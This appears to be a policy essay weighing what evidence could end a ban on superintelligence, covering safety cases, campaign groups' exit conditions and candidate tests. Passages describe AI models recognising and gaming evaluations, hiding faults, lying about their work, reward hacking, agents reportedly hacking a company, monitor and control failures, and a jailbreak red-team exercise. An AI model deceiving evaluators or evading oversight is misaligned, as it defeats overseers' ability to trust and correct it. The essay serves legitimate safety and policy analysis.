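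Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. They can't run a reactor for 30,000 years to see whether it melts down, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the basic step. If a component and its backup each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together at most once in n² uses. Two monitoring programs that each missed one dangerous action in 100, and failed independently, would both miss the same action only once in 10,000. About 300 tests of each program without a miss would be enough to support the one-in-100 figure. But if both programs run on the same AI model, they may well miss the same actions, and a superintelligence that understood both could look for an action that would get past them.

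### What if the system recognises the tests?

The calculation also assumes that the system will behave the same way in use as it does in tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Passing the tests was therefore no evidence of how much the cars polluted on an ordinary road. An AI system could do something similar without being programmed to. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

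Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 30,000 clean tests, only the 3,000 that it mistook for real use are informative, so the examiners can only claim a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than they think. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the limit is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the examiners learn nothing about how it will behave in use. They are also unlikely to know the true percentage, because a model that wanted to hide its aims would have reason to hide this too. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this problem as one reason it would be hard to rule out a deceptive system by testing alone.

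AI companies already treat evaluation awareness as a practical problem. In September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which this would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Passing tests has also proved a poor guide to real use for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, in limited use inside the company, in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. These failures could have happened even if the model had not recognised the earlier tests, since a long task gives it more chances to go wrong.

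Other evidence suggests that today's models are not very good at hiding their faults. OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model that reliably recognised tests and concealed its faults would have passed. This is somewhat reassuring about current systems, but tests catch only the models that fail to hide their faults, so the number caught reveals little about how many got through.

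Inspecting a model's internal activity and written reasoning could make up for some of what behavioural tests miss. OpenAI has programs that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also monitors the reasoning that models write down before they act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide this reasoning from the programs that grade a model during training, since the model might otherwise learn to write whatever earns a good grade. However, OpenAI's leaders warn that models become harder to supervise as they gain ability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

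### What could a safety case establish?

A safety case can combine proofs, test results and evidence from inside the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", which is a much weaker claim than that nothing can go wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk.

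A developer might argue that an AI model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument may be enough for a weak model. A superintelligence, however, would almost certainly be able to cause a disaster, and safeguards designed by people might not stop a system that outperformed everyone. The safety case would then depend mainly on showing that the system would not try, which is the hardest claim to support because the system could have hidden aims.

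OpenAI began moving towards safety cases after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

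The guidelines cover how a model is behaving, how securely its developers have contained it and how closely they monitor it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and staff could record dissent. Mowshowitz thought this was a good list to aim for, but that even doing everything on it would not be enough for OpenAI to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also wanted OpenAI to count a blocked or abandoned attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, which is sensible because such an attempt is evidence about a model's aims even if no harm results.

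By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage. It could not yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", meaning it could not count on its models to act as intended, so it relied heavily on containment during research. Containment may be a reasonable basis for a safety case about a model it can hold, but it would be a poor one for a superintelligence, especially since OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that containment alone was not enough for highly capable models.

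OpenAI has also set a condition much like the campaigners'. It said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI was proposing technical standards, not a legal ban, and said it did not intend them as a licensing scheme, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Still, if such wording always disguised a permanent ban, OpenAI would be asking for one too. It more likely expects somebody to meet the condition with evidence short of proof.

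### Could experts agree that the risk was acceptable?

Mowshowitz would settle for a low enough risk instead of proof. He argued that people handle most other dangers this way because never building the thing would also have serious downsides. A ban that ended on these terms would leave some risk of disaster. Ball considers that risk tiny, but he said in the debate that nobody honest could put it at zero. A condition requiring zero risk would therefore go unmet even if Ball were right about everything else.

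Experts would have to agree on how large the risk is and how much of it to accept, and they disagree widely about its size. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies can launch superintelligence without anything like drug regulation. They were answering somewhat different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly 9,000-fold difference.

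Tegmark said that he and three students had studied the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in stages. They calculated that control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario, and he invited anyone with a better plan to publish it. Other scientists can check this figure, and a better plan might lower it. But it won't do much to persuade someone who, like Ball, doubts that companies will build anything like the system in the calculation.

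In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This reason for doubt would remain even if everyone knew a system's aims. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, starting with how well people can monitor the models. The limits could rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman conceded that applying these criteria would take some judgement, Infobae reported.

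The 2025 signatories want development to be controllable as well as safe, so the same doubt applies to their condition. Their definition of superintelligence covers a wide range of systems, perhaps including some whose reasoning scientists could still follow with effort. Scientists might one day agree that they could control a system that barely meets the definition, but never agree that they could control one far beyond it.

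## Can the evidence be gathered while development is banned?

Experts would need evidence to agree that a superintelligence was safe enough, and Dean Ball doubts that anyone could gather it under a ban. In his opening statement in the debate that Shapira hosted, he argued that researchers can't settle whether such a system is safe by speculating. They have to build "at least big parts of it" and study it in a confined setting, which a ban on development forbids. If the government allows no exceptions, researchers can't gather the evidence and the ban never ends. If it allows one, only "the specially sanctioned group" may do the research, which gives that group a monopoly. Ball thought this might become a global cartel of governments, which he considered a danger in itself.

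He also doubted that a law could ban only superintelligence. Legislators would have to define the term, and he expected their definition to cover useful systems too. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and he imagined a law that allowed GPT-6 but banned GPT-7. This matters for his main argument because a lower limit widens the gap between the strongest system researchers may study and the one they have to judge.

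Tegmark's comparison with medicines supports Ball's argument. A drug company may develop a new drug and test it on volunteers before it is approved, whereas the 2025 statement would prohibit development. Nuclear reactors are a closer match because they need permission before construction starts. But reactor engineers can learn from reactors that have run for decades, and there is no existing superintelligence to learn from.

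### What could researchers still study?

Whether the evidence can be gathered depends on what the ban leaves legal. Even MIRI's full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is one of the strictest proposals, would leave a good deal legal. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, but could retrain them only slightly.

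Safety researchers would still have the frontier models that existed when the ban began, and they have plenty left to learn from them. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. A method that explained how today's models reach their decisions might well work on a stronger model of the same design. Findings about behaviour would carry over less well, because testing a model too weak to fool its examiners reveals little about one that could. Narrow systems, such as those that steer cars, would be less useful still. Researchers could practise proofs and inspection methods on them, but couldn't use them to learn how a general system behaves when it could gain by deceiving people.

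The draft treaty's technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, and an exemption could cover training above the upper limit. So the treaty would not make Ball's experiment illegal in every case. But permission would be hard to get, because either the United States or China could veto it. Any run above 10²² operations could also use only training methods on an approved list, so a researcher who invented a safer way to train models would have to get it onto the list before trying it at scale.

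Exemptions for low-risk work would exclude the experiments that would reveal the most about superintelligence, because those involve systems close to it and are not low-risk. A regulator who granted only safe exemptions would collect a lot of evidence about safe systems but would miss the most informative evidence about superintelligence.

Raising the limit in steps would narrow this gap. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, would apply restraint afresh at each new level of ability. He argues that it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve the problem, followed by a return to the race. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.) Developers would wait until they met the standard for the next step, take it, and then wait again. A government could do this by allowing, say, ten times more computation,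 then giving researchers time to study the result before raising the limit again. Developers would then build Ball's "big parts" gradually, and each finding would have to hold only for a system somewhat stronger than the last.

Equal steps in computation may not be equal steps in ability, though. Scher and colleagues use limits on computation only because nobody can confidently predict before a new AI is trained what it will be able to do. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. The last steps also differ from the earlier ones, because a system that behaves well while people can overpower it may behave differently once they can't, and nobody could learn that from the earlier steps, however many there were.

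The 2025 statement permits most of these steps because it would ban only superintelligence, and developers could still build and test anything weaker. Ball's argument is therefore stronger against PauseAI, which would stop development at today's level, and against any law that implemented the statement as broadly as he fears.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggested pausing first to find out whether safety research can advance without stronger models. If it can't, governments could lift the pause and raise capabilities slowly. This plan is sensible if governments can tell that research has stalled and are willing to act on it. The 2025 statement does not provide for this, because it lets development resume only after scientists agree that it will be safe. Stalled research would therefore prolong the ban, even though it might be the best reason to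 relax it.

### Would one group control the research?

A single monitored project could study systems similar to the banned ones, so its findings would be the most relevant. The project would also come closest to the monopoly Ball fears.

His fear is plausible. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto, would oversee the arrangement. MIRI mentions a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Whoever ran such a project would have the most capable AI in the world and a legal right to stop anyone else from building it. They could also keep the evidence secret from outside scientists. A broad scientific consensus would then be hard to reach even if the project succeeded, because most scientists would have to trust its results without checking them.

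Carlsmith shares the worry about concentrated power, but he doesn't think licensing has to produce a monopoly within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise review safety cases from several companies and keep their secrets. Within one country, a government can license more than one group, so Ball's conclusion that licensing leads to a single licensed group doesn't follow.

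A ban between rival countries may be hard to lift, because an inspector who judges a safety case may need to see how the system works. The United States would expect any Chinese inspector to pass that information home, and the leaked methods could speed up secret projects, shortening the delay the ban was meant to provide. Carlsmith sees no obvious neutral party that both governments would trust with such secrets. The two governments could share everything, which pushes them towards a joint project, or refuse to approve anything, which leaves no way to lift the ban. He suggests AI might help check safety cases without exposing secrets, and that several independent bodies could share the oversight, but he treats the problem as unsolved.

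Scher and colleagues answer that the present course concentrates power even more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a company to build such a system soon. It is less persuasive to Ball, because he would have to accept a powerful international authority now to prevent something he thinks will probably not happen.

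### How long would the research take?

Carlsmith says that a delay is worth having while risk is falling fast enough, however high the risk was at the start. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he roughly estimates that waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects researchers to achieve this easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

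A recent economic model can be used to estimate how long a pause would have to last. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when a regulator can promise both to keep danger below a fixed ceiling and to finish development by a fixed date. The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe would strike at a given moment if it had not done so already. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard.

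In a simplified version for a ban, let w be the yearly hazard that the banned system would pose if someone built it with today's safety knowledge, and let c be the highest hazard that society would accept. If safety knowledge grows by m each year, the hazard after t years is w·e^(−mt). Setting this equal to c and solving for t gives the length of the wait:

t = ln(w/c) / m

Suppose w is 4% and c is 1%, so ln(w/c) is about 1.39. If m is 0.5, the hazard falls by 39% a year and the ban can end after about 2.8 years. If m is 0.05, the hazard falls by 5% a year and the ban can end after about 28 years. If m is zero, the hazard never falls and the ban never ends.

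A stricter ceiling lengthens the wait by an amount that depends on m. Lowering the ceiling c from 1% to 0.1% adds 4.6 years if m is 0.5 and 46 years if m is 0.05. If c is zero, the ban never ends, however good the research is.

For anyone who would accept some risk, Ball's argument thus becomes a claim that m would be close to zero under a ban. But m could start high and then fall. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable for safety research, presumably because researchers solve the easier problems first. Suppose m starts at 0.5 and halves every year. Total learning then never exceeds 0.72, about half of the 1.39 required, so the hazard levels off at about 1.9% and the condition is never met. Critics therefore need to show only that total learning under a ban would fall short, which is easier than showing that there would be none.

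Gan's own figures are more optimistic. In his main scenario, ordinary safety research lowers the hazard by 8.3% a month, so m is about 1 a year and the wait in the example would be about 16 months. However, he derived this rate from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which a regime of safety cases cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he describes those numbers as judgements rather than estimates. If the true rate is lower, the delay grows quickly. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months at his rate would delay it by 25 months at half that rate and 52 months at a quarter.

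The terms of the ban also affect m. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no computing power of its own, so a pause that left safety researchers with none would halve their usual rate of learning. If companies instead gave the same researchers the computing power that had gone into building stronger models, they would learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual, more than four times as fast as they would with no computing power.

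Gan's model can also be used to test Ball's idea that researchers learn more from stronger systems. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive as models approach the top of the scale, and half of what researchers learned on early models is useless by the end. Even then, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points. Pausing about nine months later, when models are stronger, lowers it by 47.9 points. So even if Ball is right, an early pause would do nearly as well. But this result assumes that researchers can learn a fair amount from early models, which Ball disputes.

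Gan's model assumes a regulator can measure the hazard, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence. This problem matters more for a conditional ban than for a pause of fixed length. Carlsmith distinguishes progress in making systems safe from the ability to judge how risky they are. Scientists might work out how to build a safe superintelligence and still be unable to convince one another that they had. The ban would then stay in place even though the hazard was below the ceiling. Ball's argument is mostly about the ability to judge risk, so for an exit condition m has to measure how fast researchers can demonstrate safety, which may be slower than how fast they achieve it.

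### How much safety research needs the strongest models?

Nobody has measured m, with or without a ban. What is known about past safety research gives some support to each side.

Newer models have revealed problems that researchers with only older models might have predicted but couldn't have studied or tried to fix. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially those trained to reason at length, lie to their users and find unintended ways to score well on tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. OpenAI's model for long tasks also failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

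MIRI's researchers go further and expect much harder problems to appear only at levels of AI ability where people could not recover from a failure. Ball starts from a premise close to this but concludes that the experiment should not be forbidden, while MIRI's researchers conclude that it should not be run until people understand far more. If they are right about the problems, exemptions and small steps would not supply the decisive evidence, because collecting it would carry the risk that the ban exists to prevent. Scientists would have to rely on theory good enough to predict a system's behavior before anyone built it.

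Some useful work of that kind needs no frontier model. Tegmark and his students calculated how often weaker AI systems would lose control of stronger ones, and did so without building either. Researchers can also develop programs that check proofs, or try to define harm more precisely. The LessWrong commenter claimed that "basically no effort has gone into theoretical alignment". If that's true, the limited results so far are only weak evidence that theoretical work can't succeed. But theorists who can't test their ideas on new systems may spend years developing ideas that are wrong.

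Scher and colleagues say that alignment research has achieved little so far, and researchers have had access to ever stronger models. This may mean that stronger models have not helped much, in which case a ban would do little to slow safety research, and m would be low with or without a ban. Critics can reply that the research would have achieved even less without those models.

AI systems might raise m by doing the research themselves. Carlsmith regards human researchers as too scarce and too slow for the harder versions of the problem, and he thinks a slowdown should mainly make room for safety research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. This research needs capable models and a lot of computing power to run them. A ban on training stronger models could leave both available, and MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models in monitored facilities. But the draft also aims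 to stop development before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research in general, so it might prevent the most useful research assistants from being built.

Scher and colleagues doubt that such assistants would be enough. Early ones may be unable to solve the hardest problems quickly, or may have aims of their own and give researchers bad advice. More capable ones would be better at the work but more dangerous to build. A later ban would leave safety researchers with stronger models, but if some of those models are already dangerous, governments will have to control how people run them as well as how companies train new ones.

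Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, because they think even the cleverest people alive are not clever enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, and he thinks the enhanced researchers would probably have to experiment on real AI systems eventually. On this plan, m might stay close to zero for many years and then rise sharply, so observers in the early years would struggle to distinguish the pause from a permanent ban.

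A ban may not last that long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, and he thinks governments could enforce one for at least a few years, but he doubts they could for decades. In the example with a 4% hazard and a 1% ceiling, researchers with five years would need an m of about 0.28, which would cut the remaining hazard by about 24% a year. With an m of 0.05, the hazard would still be above 3% after five years.

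## What evidence do campaigners say would end the ban?

Researchers working against a deadline like that would need an exit condition that specifies what they must show and whom they must convince. To be usable, the condition should also let outsiders track progress toward meeting it, and it should be strict enough to exclude unsafe systems while remaining possible to meet. The campaign groups' documents vary widely in how well they meet this standard, and some groups have published more than one version of their condition.

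### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute named a stricter exit condition more than a year before the 2025 statement. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) proposed two restrictions with different end conditions. A pause on new frontier training runs would last "until adequate oversight, safety, and regulatory mechanisms are in place", which governments could arrange without anyone showing that superintelligence is safe. A moratorium on superintelligence would last at least 15 years, then continue until developers could offer "satisfactory and provable safety guarantees". The institute also wanted people around the world to deliberate and consent first. In the summary at the top of the same page, it left out "provable" and asked only for guarantees in proportion to the risks.

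No evidence could shorten the 15-year moratorium. If a developer produced a perfect proof in the third year, the moratorium would still run for another twelve, and a critic could fairly say that the ban had nothing to do with evidence during that time. The institute could reply that governments and the public need time to prepare even for a safe superintelligence. The 2025 statement sets no minimum period and asks for scientific consensus instead of proof, so a developer might satisfy it sooner. Its signatories endorsed only that later wording.

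The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, may want something stricter than either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an essay by Aguirre as an example of the view that nobody should ever develop AI above certain levels. An agreement based on that view would set no condition for ending the ban. But this is Finke's interpretation, given in a single sentence, and Aguirre's institute asks for a ban that can end.

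Max Tegmark's licensing proposal comes closer to a working test. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark explained it using the example of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have let through a drug that caused missing kidneys. Regulators therefore have independent experts weigh every side effect found in trials against the drug's benefits. For AI, the government would name the harms that society won't accept. Tegmark's examples included overthrowing the US government and teaching terrorists to make biological weapons. The company would have to show that the harms were small enough to accept.

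A system could fail this test, and Tegmark says who would judge it. But drug trials produce figures because some patients suffer side effects. Nobody can run a trial in which a few AI systems overthrow the government, so figures for the worst harms would have to come from a safety case. The test also differs from the statement Tegmark was defending. Experts who weighed harms against benefits could approve a system that most scientists distrusted and most of the public did not want, but the statement would still forbid it.

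Dean Ball replied that the list of harms would not stay short. He expected people in a democracy to add requirements unrelated to catastrophe, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses. Established industries could then use the regulator to block changes that were good for everyone else.

### PauseAI

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* lists the possibility that a pause might last too long among the dangers of the group's own proposal. PauseAI takes this worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of AI. If fear of AI kept growing, all AI development could become taboo or illegal, and humanity would lose the benefits for good. PauseAI's remedy is "clearly stating under what conditions AI development should resume".

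In one passage, they say development should wait for "a good enough consensus that we know how to develop aligned AIs", however powerful those AIs are, and for systems that let people develop them carefully and democratically. In another, they say development should resume when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI.

Either condition could be met without the other. Scientists might reach a good enough consensus without proof, which would end the ban under the first wording but not the second. Or a company might prove that some small, narrow AI was safe. Read literally, the second wording could accept that proof, though PauseAI surely doesn't mean it to. The proof wouldn't satisfy the first wording, which demands much more knowledge because "however powerful" covers every system that anyone might ever build.

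PauseAI's FAQ also requires democratic control, which is vaguer still. A vote in parliament, a licence from an elected government or oversight by a treaty body might each count. Much of the world's population lives under unelected governments, some of which would have to sign the treaty. If all of them had to become democracies first, the pause could continue even after the technical problems were solved.

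PauseAI does offer developers a smaller test. A regulator could approve particular training runs, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems, if somebody could first assure their safety. The ban would cover any general model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), any that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and any that its developers expected to outperform GPT-4. Leading models passed GPT-4 long ago, so almost every ambitious new general-purpose model would need approval. The regulator would need some assurance of safety before a run, but researchers want these runs partly to learn about safety. Setting a modest standard for each run, rather than demanding proof, would solve this problem. If nobody can give the assurance, PauseAI falls back on raising human intelligence by other means, as Yudkowsky and Soares would.

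### MIRI

MIRI's researchers have written the most about how a halt might end and are the most open about not knowing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would lift a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". They think this would probably take years or decades of focused work, and say the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for it. They say the halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

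A halt of centuries would be permanent for everyone now alive, so critics could quote that phrase with some justification. But Barnett and Scher would allow narrow systems for biology and medicine from the start and permit more as researchers understood AI better. They also ask what conditions would make it safe to let one secure, closely monitored project continue during the halt. They leave this and most other questions about the long moratorium open because they expect far more people to be working on them by then.

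Two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it justifies confidence, so "justified confidence" isn't a test. But the word "justified" does mean that the condition would not be met just because a government grew tired of the halt or a company felt sure of its own model.

Scher and colleagues were more specific in the draft treaty. They suggested four conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open to debate:

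- a strong field of alignment research that has spent years successfully solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

An outsider could check at least two of these conditions: whether the monitored project exists and whether companies keep their models secure. Neither would show that a superintelligence was safe. Controls on misuse restrain people but don't change the system's own aims. Finke notes that a global project would reduce the risk only indirectly, by letting its managers spend more on safety, and they would still need some rule for when to stop and when to continue. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the ban in force by staying out.

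The track record is more promising, because researchers can start building one on the models they already have. But if, as MIRI believes, the hardest difficulties appear only in systems too powerful for anyone to correct, researchers would learn little about those difficulties from ten years of success with weaker systems. Even an excellent record might not give someone who shares MIRI's pessimism justified confidence, though someone less pessimistic would want the halt to end.

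The draft's technical body could also require evaluations of the models that developers train within the limits. It would choose its own methods, and the results would help to determine whether the limits need revising. Scher and colleagues do not say which results would justify raising a limit, so a government that wanted to keep the limits could accept every test result and still dispute what it meant.

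They also allow the list of conditions to grow, writing that world leaders may wish to require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability as well. This is close to what Ball predicted, except that safety researchers have suggested it before any politician could. Adding a requirement can only lower the chance of an exit or leave it unchanged. Suppose that each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of being met within 30 years, independently of the others. The chance that all four are met is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With three more requirements of the same difficulty, it falls to about 8%. In practice, success on one would probably help with others, so the true figures would be higher.

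Scher and colleagues also mention a way the halt could end that has nothing to do with safety. If leaders came to fear that a secret project would soon build superintelligence anyway, they might weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

### ControlAI and the AI Futures Project

On its campaign page, ControlAI asks countries to prevent superintelligent AI from being created "by anyone, anywhere". Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three stages, and in the last one researchers would develop a science of intelligence, ways to measure intelligence, and methods of engineering AI that is safe by design.

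The plan aims to block superintelligence for 20 years. This is an estimate of how long its measures would hold if governments carried them out properly, so the ban would not expire after 20 years. The conditions for starting the last stage are political. Governments must have prevented rogue development and built lasting institutions. The plan's "concrete conditions" are for protecting humanity from extinction, and they don't specify a result that would let developers build superintelligence. ControlAI also lists measuring intelligence as work still to be done, so it is unlikely to have set a pass mark already.

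Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had earlier proposed something closer to a test. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil wanted companies to demonstrate the safety of critical systems "through verifiable criteria" before developing them, with the burden of proof on the company. However, only a single international body called MAGIC could develop AI above a "moratorium threshold", so a company could not do so even with excellent safety evidence. PauseAI says that MAGIC is not its proposal, because one organisation would be a single point of failure.

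The AI Futures Project proposes slowing AI development rather than setting a standard of proof. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a new essay whose six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027, the group's widely read first essay. The new essay proposes slowing research, forcing AI companies to disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries, so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to develop. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

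*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which appears to summarise the technical side of the same plan, says that limited resources would sometimes lead developers to go ahead at substantial risk when waiting seemed more dangerous. They might never learn exactly how large the risk was. The paper calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan". The first of the plan's four phases ends when AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold, a milestone that measures AI's ability rather than its safety.

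The fault in this plan is that superintelligence would eventually arrive whether or not anyone had shown it was safe, so the plan can't sensibly be called a permanent ban. Kokotajlo also signed the 2025 statement, which would keep superintelligence banned for as long as scientists disagreed about its safety. The two positions are compatible if he sees the statement as what the world should do and the slower schedule as what it might manage, but the ban and the schedule would end under different conditions.

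### Three results that could serve as tests

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has collected more specific candidates from existing technical work. He assumes that an international agreement caps the computation used in training and that its members raise the cap in steps, each time somebody meets a condition. A council of experts could judge the results. AI would still improve under such a cap as developers found better data and algorithms, so researchers could try the tests on increasingly capable models without breaking the agreement. (MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms too, which would leave less room for this.)

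One candidate for evidence that would end the ban is a formal guarantee for a useful class of systems. Finke starts from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe code. Researchers would have to carry it out for systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit expected from unrestricted AI. This rules out passing with a provably safe toy system, which PauseAI's wording would allow. But "significant" needs a number, and economists would have to forecast the benefits of systems that nobody has built.

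Success would justify letting people build that particular class of systems, but it could also weaken the case for lifting the rest of the ban. If those systems supplied most of what people hoped to gain from AI, there would be less reason to risk building others, and governments might sensibly keep the others banned.

Finke also imagines a list of precisely stated mathematical problems, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, whose solutions would give safe AI a foundation. Anyone could see whether mathematicians had solved them, and AI systems might now help a good deal in solving them. But the negotiators would have to know in advance which problems mattered, and if they chose the wrong ones, the ban could end after proofs that were irrelevant to safety.

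Another candidate is adversarial testing, in which people with a strong incentive spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a model produce harmful material. To pass, a model above a set level of ability would have to produce none. Finke takes the method from a 2025 experiment, which he credits to Zou and colleagues. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to get the system to comply with ten harmful requests, and none of them succeeded with all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to anyone, and within five days several people got harmful answers to all ten.

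The first result was weaker than it sounds. Many testers got harmful answers to some of the requests. A tester with an independent 50% chance of success on each request would succeed on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so a system that often gave harmful answers could still face many testers without any of them succeeding on all ten. Under Finke's stricter rule of no harmful output at all, the system had failed before the public challenge began.

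Three thousand hours is also little compared with ordinary use. If a model has ten million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour a day trying to break it, they would put in 1,000 hours a day and match the testers' whole effort in three days. The five-day result suggests that a fixed number of testing hours should be far larger, or that the public should take part before anyone declares a pass. The 3/n limit on the failure rate doesn't help much here because it assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, while attackers learn from each other.

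A major strength of this test is that someone has run it and a system has done badly. Developers can improve their safeguards and try again. But the test covers only misuse by people, and a model could refuse every harmful request while still having dangerous aims of its own.

The remaining candidate is meant to address that danger. Some researchers try to break down a neural network's internal activity into "features", the distinct concepts it uses to work out an answer. If they could list every feature, say when each one appears, and show that together they account for the model's outputs, they would have a good idea of what the model might do. A model above a set level of ability would pass only if a complete set of intelligible features could explain its outputs.

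Finke concedes that nobody has agreed on a precise version of this, although most researchers who study the insides of AI models take this general approach. The hard part is making the list of features complete. Researchers could rebuild a model's outputs from the listed features alone and measure how far they differed from the real ones. But if the list accounted for 99% of the model's behaviour, a rare plan to deceive might be in the remaining 1%. A superintelligence might also use concepts that no person has, so people might not understand even a complete list.

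Finke recommends none of these tests in particular and says none would be enough alone. He also thinks governments should prepare for sudden job losses and international upheaval, and suggests that each country might have to file a report on its plans in a set format. That condition would be easy to check, but a government could meet it by filing a bad plan.

### Which conditions could a developer actually pass?

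The table shows the answers to four questions about the main conditions. "No pass mark" means that a system could do badly and nobody could say it had failed.

| Condition | Could an outsider observe it? | Who judges? | Could a system fail? | Is there a believable route to passing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Partly, through surveys | Nobody named | No pass mark | Unclear |
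| Measured harms and benefits | Yes, if the evidence is public | Independent experts | Yes | For weaker systems; doubtful for superintelligence |
| Provable safety and democratic control | The proof, yes; the control, hardly | Perhaps a safety agency | Yes, if the proof is faulty | Only for small programs so far |
| Justified confidence | No | Nobody named | No pass mark | No roadmap yet |
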